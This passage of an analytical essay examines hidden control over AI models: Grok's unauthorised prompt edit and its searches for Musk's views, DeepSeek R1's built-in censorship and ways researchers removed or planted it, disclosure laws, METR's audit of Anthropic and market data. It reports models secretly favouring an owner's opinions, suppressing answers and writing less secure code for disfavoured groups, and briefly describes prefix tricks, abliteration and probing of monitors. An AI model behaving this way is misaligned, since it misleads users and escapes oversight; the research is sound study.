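xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political subject. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review every alteration. It also promised stricter checks on employees who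 edit prompts and a team to watch for problems at all hours.

This was the second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored some of its sources, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change then too. After the second incident, xAI admitted that the person responsible had bypassed its review process, but Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the company did not name them. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained such extensive access without anyone noticing at first. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a junior employee acted alone or someone senior gave an order. xAI also did not say whether the same change had led Grok to question the Holocaust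 death toll, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Publishing the prompts would not by itself prevent a repeat, since an employee who secretly edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. But a reader who noticed strange answers could compare them with the published text and conclude that something else must be causing them, which is roughly what happened two months later.

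### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Within days, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering a political question. Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians, and 54 of the 64 citations in the response concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour on other subjects, including immigration.

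Grok displayed a record of its reasoning and searches, which made the behaviour easy to see. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying for an account and asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict. On the first attempt, the answer was "Israel", but the record also showed a search of X for Musk's posts about the conflict and a note that his stance could provide context "given his influence".

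The behaviour varied. In one example reported by another user, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran a wider search and produced a long comparison of both sides. Someone who tried only the "one" wording could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Willison also got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which did not mention Musk. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties on controversial subjects, which Grok was arguably breaking. A hidden order in the prompt was therefore unlikely but still possible, since a chatbot may repeat its prompt inaccurately. Willison's best guess was that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his opinions as a guide to its own.

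On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the prompt had earlier included a comment that a fix to the underlying model was on its way.

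The published prompt therefore allowed outsiders to rule out the simplest explanation and read the exact wording of the repair. They could not learn from it why training had produced the behaviour, whether anyone at xAI had noticed it before release, or whether the promised fix to the model ever arrived. xAI had not published a system card, which might have helped. The new line also instructed Grok not to draw on Musk's stated beliefs, but a model that had learned those beliefs in training could still repeat them without searching. After the repair, users would no longer see searches that could alert them to this.

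*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the research agenda that defines secret loyalties, mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok did not have a secret loyalty in the paper's sense, because nobody intended this behavior. The effect on users was similar, however, because the views of a widely used chatbot's owner were influencing its political answers without users' knowledge.

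### Censorship inside DeepSeek R1

Outsiders got only a partial view of Grok from its prompt and reasoning record. When DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, researchers could examine the model on their own computers. DeepSeek's app avoided some political questions, as expected under Chinese rules that require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", but users did not know whether the censorship was in the app or in the model.

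Both DeepSeek's official app and its R1 model censor answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters on DeepSeek's servers interrupt or overwrite the app's answers about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed that R1 also censors itself when people run it without the app. They gathered questions on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, discarded any that other companies' models flagged as harmful, and kept 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China.

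The researchers could not use those questions to measure how often R1 censors, because they had deliberately chosen questions that it censored. They wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. Its lowest rate was two thirds, on the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have focused on some languages more than others during training.

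The security company CrowdStrike found a less predictable effect when it gave R1 50 programming tasks, with and without telling it whom the code was for (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of R1's programs without such details and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This gap alone is weak evidence, because CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of customer and place, with 250 answers for each, and a gap that large between two of them would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when it mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

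DeepSeek's R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, with no filter around them, so the refusals had to come from the model. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. It thinks that training the model to follow the Communist Party's views may have linked certain names with bad behaviour in general.

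In these refusals, R1's reasoning showed that it could do the task. Its reasoning also gives clues to information missing from its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its answers on 99 heavily censored subjects. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did.

Even with access to the weights, researchers have reached conflicting results. Naseh and colleagues tested the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and found censorship on at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. But *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that three of the same models refused sensitive questions more often than harmful ones, and often skipped their reasoning on the sensitive questions. The two studies used different questions. The settings may also matter, because DeepSeek recommends starting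 the answer in a way that forces its models to reason.

### Changing a censored model

People who have the weights can also try to remove the censorship. Naseh and colleagues noticed that R1 usually began its reasoning on harmless questions with the words "Okay, the user is asking". When they inserted this phrase at the start of the reasoning, repeating it if necessary, R1 fully answered about 98% of the questions it had censored. The search company Perplexity instead retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored subjects. Its version, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions.

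An uncensored answer may still be wrong. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, rated the original R1's forced answers more accurate than those of Perplexity's R1-1776 in 62.5% of comparisons, and another OpenAI model did so in 58%. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges were also AI models and may have made mistakes.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* asked several models 145 political questions in Chinese. DeepSeek's refused about 36%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. Counting refusals can miss bias, though, because a model that has stopped refusing may have learned to answer with propaganda. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals in one family of models fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while its answers reached the maximum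 score on a scale of pro-Party slant. A single AI judge scored the slant, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one of them is.

Frank also removed the pattern associated with political sensitivity from the activations of four models. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth often substituted the wrong historical events, apparently because the same pattern carried some of its factual knowledge.

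A more popular method, *abliteration*, removes the pattern associated with refusing requests of any kind. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two open models with versions that hobbyists had altered this way. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but the tests are easy to repeat. The altered version of Alibaba's Qwen no longer refused questions about 1989, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Adding a four-sentence system prompt moved its answers almost all the way to Taiwan's position.

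The other model came from the American company Nvidia. When Ko asked it whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, the probability that it answered yes was 91% in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and 6% in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Ko found that text about Taiwan in simplified characters used the People's Republic's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters. The model may therefore have picked up the bias from its training data without Nvidia intending it. Nvidia's documentation also lists training data generated by Chinese companies' models, but it doesn't show whether this data contributed to the bias.

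Researchers can sometimes narrow down the cause by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the raw version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to match the finished version's activations on harmless text. The two versions still differed sharply on subjects that are sensitive in China, more than on any other group of subjects. The same test on Meta's Llama 2 showed no such gap. This suggests that Alibaba's later training introduced the difference, although it doesn't show what anyone intended.

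People can add censorship to open models as well as remove it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, and the model trained on them censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions on the subject. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. A government or company that wanted a censored version of an honest open model could make one just as easily.

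### How the cases came out

| Route to exposure | Case | What outsiders learned | What they still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own disclosure | Fable 5 | That the limit existed, what it was for and how it might work | Which requests it had weakened |
| Users' tests | Grok, May 2025 | That something had changed, within hours | Who had changed it, and on whose orders |
| Visible reasoning | Grok 4 | That it searched for Musk's views | Whether his views shaped answers when it did not search |
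| Open weights | DeepSeek R1 | That the model itself was censored, and how to alter it | What training had caused this, and who chose the subjects |

Only Anthropic's disclosure revealed a hidden limit before anyone noticed its effects. Users might never have found the limit by testing, because it affected so few requests and the answers still looked helpful. But the disclosure depended on Anthropic choosing to write the passage, and critics then punished the company for the admission. A less scrupulous competitor could decide to leave such limits out of its own disclosures.

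Users can test a system at no expense to the developer and without its consent. This worked on Grok in May because the answers were so strange, and in July because Grok showed its reasoning. A developer can stop showing the reasoning, or train a model to leave incriminating content out of it. R1 often gave its stock answers with no reasoning, so researchers could tell that something was unusual but not what it was.

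After DeepSeek released R1's weights, it could not stop Naseh and colleagues from running the model or Perplexity from retraining it, but it could keep censoring its own app. Exposure led Anthropic and xAI to change Fable and Grok for everyone within days. They may have acted quickly because Anthropic's critics included customers and xAI was embarrassed. A company with a government's backing or users who could not easily leave would have less reason to hurry.

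### Control that nobody has exposed

All these cases are known because somebody discovered them. They are therefore weak evidence of how much hidden control exists, and they probably make it look clumsier than it is. Suppose companies had hidden ten blatant and ten subtle preferences or limits in their models, and outsiders discovered 90% of the blatant ones but only 5% of the subtle ones. The public would know of about nine blatant cases and perhaps one subtle case. Someone who studied only those would conclude that hidden control is nearly always blatant, even though half of it was subtle.

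The record also depends on what people choose to look for. Researchers have tested Chinese models for political censorship many times because they already knew which subjects the Chinese government censors. Frank screened 46 models and found that leading Western ones did not treat questions critical of China's government differently from comparable questions about the West. That is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether those models favour their own developers, investors or governments on subjects nobody has thought to test.

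## Disclosure in practice: what the public, evaluators and governments are shown

Outsiders could object to Fable 5's hidden limit only because Anthropic had described it in a system card. Apart from what they see in its answers, most of what people know about a leading model comes from documents its developer wrote. Developers publish some of these by choice and others because the law requires them to. They also show evaluators and governments material that the public never sees.

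### Scoring what developers publish

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities have measured how much developers publish. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. The researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, with one point for each item it discloses adequately. Developers see their scores before publication and can contest them.

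In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), 32 of the questions concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of these is whether the developer discloses the wages of the workers who prepare its data. Another 33 questions concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 35 concern how people get it and use it. The researchers redesigned the questions for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

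| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers searched public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers submitted reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers submitted reports, and the researchers wrote the other six | 41 |

Most of the rise in 2024 came from new disclosures. Developers gave the researchers previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions, and it then became public. The eight developers that appeared in both editions gained 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI only one. The average of 58 overstates the industry's transparency, because five of the 19 developers the researchers approached didn't take part. If those five had scored 37, the average for all 19 would have been about 52.

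The 2025 score of 41 shows how little most developers disclose by the newer standard. The drop from the earlier score doesn't prove that they became more secretive, since the questions and the list of companies had both changed. IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all the questions, although IBM doesn't build the most capable models and has fewer secrets that competitors would want.

In 2024 developers were most secretive about the copyright status of their training data, outsiders' access to that data, the people who label it, and the effects of their models on society. They earned 46% of the available points for disclosing what went into their models, compared with 61% for the models themselves and 65% for distribution and use. Secrecy about data especially hinders anyone looking for a preference planted in a model.

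### What a high score can hide

An index of published documents can't show whether the documents are true or complete. The care-home firm could describe its data sources, energy use and complaints procedure in detail but leave out the few thousand examples that taught its assistant to favour the owner's homes. It could still get an excellent score, because the researchers don't inspect training files.

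A score also doesn't measure how well a developer behaves. A company earns a point for disclosing what it pays its data workers, however little it pays them. Every question counts equally, so a developer can make up for withholding an outside assessment of its model's risks by publishing its carbon emissions. The researchers score one flagship model per developer, which in 2024 the developer chose itself, so the index reveals little about models that a company keeps for its own use.

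Publishing comparisons can still change what companies do. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study that found three companies' facial-analysis systems were much more accurate for some groups of people than for others. When researchers repeated the tests about a year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Two companies that the original study hadn't covered had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. Five companies are a small sample, but this difference makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway. However, the study measured how the products performed, and a company can improve its transparency score without changing its product.

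### What the law requires, and who receives it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of general-purpose models and adds duties for the most powerful ones. Developers can show that they comply with the EU Act by following a voluntary code of practice.

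| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | An account of how the developer manages severe risks | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
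| EU AI Act and code | A summary of the training data and, where it would help to manage a serious risk, summaries of safety documents | Technical documentation on request, full safety reports from developers that follow the code, and reports of serious incidents |

Under the California, New York and EU rules, the public mostly learns what a developer plans to do, while officials learn more about what has gone wrong. Those officials work at California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the European Commission's AI Office. California exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request.

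SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, which at least gives a regulator an idea of what to look for.

None of these laws requires developers to publish their models' weights or training files, and the American ones do little about a modest secret loyalty. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An assistant that sends families to the wrong care home falls far short of that threshold. The law's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. The EU code is somewhat broader because developers that follow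 it must assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, which might cover a model that secretly influenced how a government's advisers understood a merger.

### Specifications as promises

Outsiders can judge a model against a published specification of how it should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, sets out whose instructions the model should follow when OpenAI, a business customer and a user disagree, and forbids the model to steer users towards its own agenda. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to consider the harm its conduct could do to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight when advising people. It also tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

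These commitments matter when someone finds a bias. Suppose a researcher asked Claude to compare hundreds of pairs of equally good products, swapped the makers' names at random, and found that Claude favoured Anthropic's. The researcher could cite the passage of the constitution that the model had breached, whereas without the constitution Anthropic could reply that it had never promised neutrality.

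A specification is weak evidence of what a company trained its model to do. The same company writes the document and chooses the training examples, and outsiders can't check whether the two match. If a model violates its specification, the cause could as easily be bad training as a secret order. Grok was instructed to seek sources representing all sides, yet it searched for Musk's opinions, apparently without anyone intending it to.

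A specification may also leave out the models that matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream, generally available Claude models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. If a company trained a hidden loyalty into a model that only its own staff used, it might not break any published promise.

### Models used inside the company

Developers increasingly use their best models to write training code, generate data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report regularly on any model doing such work, whether or not customers can also use it. SB 53 and the EU code already require developers to tell officials something about internal use, but don't specify what.

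| Subject | Examples of what developers would report | What it could reveal about power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models | How far the company is ahead of what the public can see |
| Use | How long models work without supervision, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Whether models are shaping their successors unchecked |
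| Safeguards | How the company monitors its models, and whether it has tried to defeat the monitoring | How easily someone could misuse a model unnoticed |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Whether a few executives have abilities that nobody else has |

Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give the details to regulators, or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. They recommend fresh test scores after every major internal update, and at least every 90 days. They worry that if a company announced a big shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel forced to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a reason to inform rivals, because firms in it can restrain one another only if they learn of internal progress soon enough. A confidential report to a regulator would help them do so only if the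 regulator could warn the other firms.

Some evidence suggests that outside inspection of internal systems works. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers have found ways past unreleased safety filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened those filters.

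These companies wanted to know about their mistakes. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers in general benefit from identifying worrying uses before they become incidents. That holds for accidents, but an executive who had ordered staff to plant a loyalty in a model would want the report to omit it, and would probably have a say in who wrote it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine its research much more closely than any of these laws requires. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's work on new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly for analysing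 data.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

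Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Combined scores from many tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

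*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes METR's agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

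| METR's finding | What readers can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | How the figure changes under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI accounts for most of the speed-up | Very little, and METR calls its 80% a subjective estimate | How METR ruled out other causes |
| No clear bottleneck will stop the speed-up | Almost nothing | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
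| Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold | The published threshold, which they can compare with METR's estimate | The figures in Anthropic's private documents |

Even the redacted version gave readers new information. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, neither worked on the assessment nor saw the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra compared the public text with Anthropic's safety policy and judged that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the earlier pace.

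### The public and private versions

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

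The public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it was to a threshold it had set. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold, which readers could not have established from the public version.

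In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a smaller discrepancy. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and badly framed. It agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. METR then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the public text.

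On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had warned investors before METR published that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company that plans to sell shares has to tell buyers about serious risks, so securities law may have done as much as the evaluators to prompt the disclosure.

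### Legislators who asked for more

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted assessment. The company refused a week later. In a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off".

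Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic says it worries that competitors would learn how to go faster, but a committee that kept its copy secure wouldn't tell them. The company could still object that committees leak, or that agreeing to this request would mean having to agree to dozens more from other countries.

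In August, U.S. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information but less than the members had asked for, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

A company doesn't have to answer a legislator's letter, but some agencies can compel it to respond. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded that Anthropic executives testify in a consumer protection investigation, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena METR's full report.

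### Officials as a check, and as another power

Governments can also see models before the public does, and can restrict them. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in practice.

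In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Customers could see that Anthropic's models were no longer available, and the government reversed the decision within three weeks. But without seeing the rules, outsiders can't judge whether officials had good grounds for the decision, or whether they would treat a company with better political connections the same way.

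Companies restrict access as well. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. If officials also influence who qualifies, the public may not know whether the company or the government rejected an applicant.

Confidential disclosure to officials can check a company's power when the officials have a legal duty to act on certain findings, must give reasons and can lose in court. But it makes officials a second group that the public can't hold to account when they learn what a model can do before anyone else, decide in secret who may use it, and perhaps use it themselves. A government that buys AI from the companies it inspects also has a reason to keep quiet about a fault that suits it.

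Sending the same report to several bodies reduces that danger but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 50% chance of suppressing an embarrassing finding and a 5% chance of leaking a technical secret. Using four recipients that act independently, such as a regulator, a court and two committees led by opposing parties, cuts the chance of suppression from 50% to about 6% but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to about 19%. That is probably a good tradeoff for a finding about a hidden loyalty, whose disclosure harms few people except the principal, but it would be a bad one for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous.

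Governments could avoid much of this dilemma by publishing their criteria for withdrawing a model, the grounds for each decision and the procedure for appeal. These need not include anything that would help a hacker or a competitor.

### Independent auditors as a middle course

Auditors outside both the company and the government are an obvious compromise if the public can't see everything and officials may abuse what they see. Anthropic took this view in October 2026, when it announced that it had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but outside evaluators could see that material and publish their conclusions.

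Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Gyges suspects an attempt to evade real oversight, which amounts to a charge of transparency-washing.

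METR's conduct so far doesn't support the worst of these suspicions. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, criticised the company's reasoning and contradicted the impression the August report gave. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have left all of that out. The objection about power is much stronger, since METR can embarrass the company but can't make it release a document, retrain a model or renew METR's access. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften their criticism without noticing, and a few blunt reports can't rule that out.

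In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written about six weeks before METR published the assessment, Cotra warns against relying on evaluators' verdicts. Cotra argues that the science of keeping AI under control is too young for conventional audits, because companies make few claims precise enough to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work, scientists without a financial stake could draw their own conclusions, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, and METR acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement more than they should.

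Cotra's proposal and Anthropic's redactions conflict less than they seem to. Information about how a company monitors its agents would mostly help others make their own systems safer, although some details would help people evade the monitoring. Information about which research methods have sped up training would mostly help rivals go faster. An independent referee could separate the two kinds. At present Anthropic decides, and it has a commercial reason to classify doubtful cases as information that would help rivals.

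Legislators could strengthen the arrangement without making more secrets public. They could give accredited auditors a right of access that a company couldn't revoke, let someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions, and require a second team to examine the redacted evidence separately. If two teams with different funders and personal ties reached the same conclusion, readers would have less need to trust either team. But the extra access would give thieves more targets, and the government could still exclude auditors it disliked because it would choose whom to accredit.

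The auditors would also need a broader assignment. METR went to Anthropic to measure the pace of research, and worked from records and interviews without testing the unreleased models. Such an investigation could reveal that a company was further ahead than it had admitted, but would probably miss a loyalty hidden in one of those models.

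## Market evidence: do open weights spread control or entrench it?

METR could study Anthropic's research only because the company gave it access. Anyone can run a model with open weights without permission, and supporters expect this to spread control of AI among many more companies and countries. If they are right, a large share of business should run on models that no single supplier can withdraw. Market data on this conflicts, mostly because researchers count different things.

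### Where the 88% figure comes from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for an estimated 88% of American businesses' use of language models, according to *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies how much of their AI work used each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each operation and checked them against published accounts where it could.

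The result approximates spending on models that a company's own software calls over the internet. Adding figures from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) shows how the shares changed:

| Company | 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 77% | 88% |

The three companies' combined share of the market grew even as they took business from one another. OpenAI lost nearly half its share in two years despite its early lead. But Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) found that only 11% of teams had switched provider in the previous year, so much of the change may have come from new spending.

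Open models' share of this market fell from 19% to 11% during 2025, and Chinese models had only 1%. These figures probably understate how much businesses use open models, because a company that downloads weights and runs them on rented computers pays the owner of the computers and may pay the model's developer nothing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first, which is another reason to look at other data.

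### Spending, requests and developers

Langfuse (2025) sells software that records what AI applications do. In its September 2025 data from more than 20,000 organisations, OpenAI had a 55% share, Google 13% and Anthropic 7%. The same three companies led as in Menlo's data, with a combined 76%, but Anthropic's share was less than a fifth of the one Menlo reported.

Open models do much better on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Mozilla reports that an open model received the most requests there for the first time when DeepSeek overtook Google in August 2026. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed developers.

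| What the figure measures | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses' estimated spending on models | November 2025 | Three companies 88%, open models 11% |
| Use recorded by Langfuse | September 2025 | The same three companies 76% |
| Text processed through OpenRouter | August 2026 | Eight of the ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese |
| Developers who use each kind of model | 2026 | Open 79%, closed 71%, including 50% who use both |

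These results can all be true at once. If a company sends 80% of its text to an open model at $1 per million tokens and 20% to a closed one at $15, the open model accounts for only 21% of its spending. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes it easy to shop around.

Spending is a better measure than use of who can afford to build the next model, but use better reflects whose model shapes the answers people get. The closed companies were far ahead on spending in 2025, but the 88% figure is now a year old and predates the strongest open models.

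### A lag of about four months

Businesses might prefer closed models simply because they are better. Open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Mozilla found a similar lag of 4.4 months using METR's measurements of the longest tasks models can complete, with length defined as the time a person would need. With that lag, the best closed model at any given moment can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

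The same lag leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla's ratio assumes that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If the doubling time halved, a 4.4-month lead would let closed models handle tasks three times as long as open models can. Both estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any better models that companies keep for internal use.

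The gap also depends on the type of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of operating a computer by typed commands, against 88.8 for a leading OpenAI model. On professional tasks graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, meaning graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

Kimi K3 scored within two points of Fable 5 on a general index, at 30% of Fable 5's list price. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, has fallen about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. A business that stays with a closed model therefore often has a cheaper alternative that is nearly as good.

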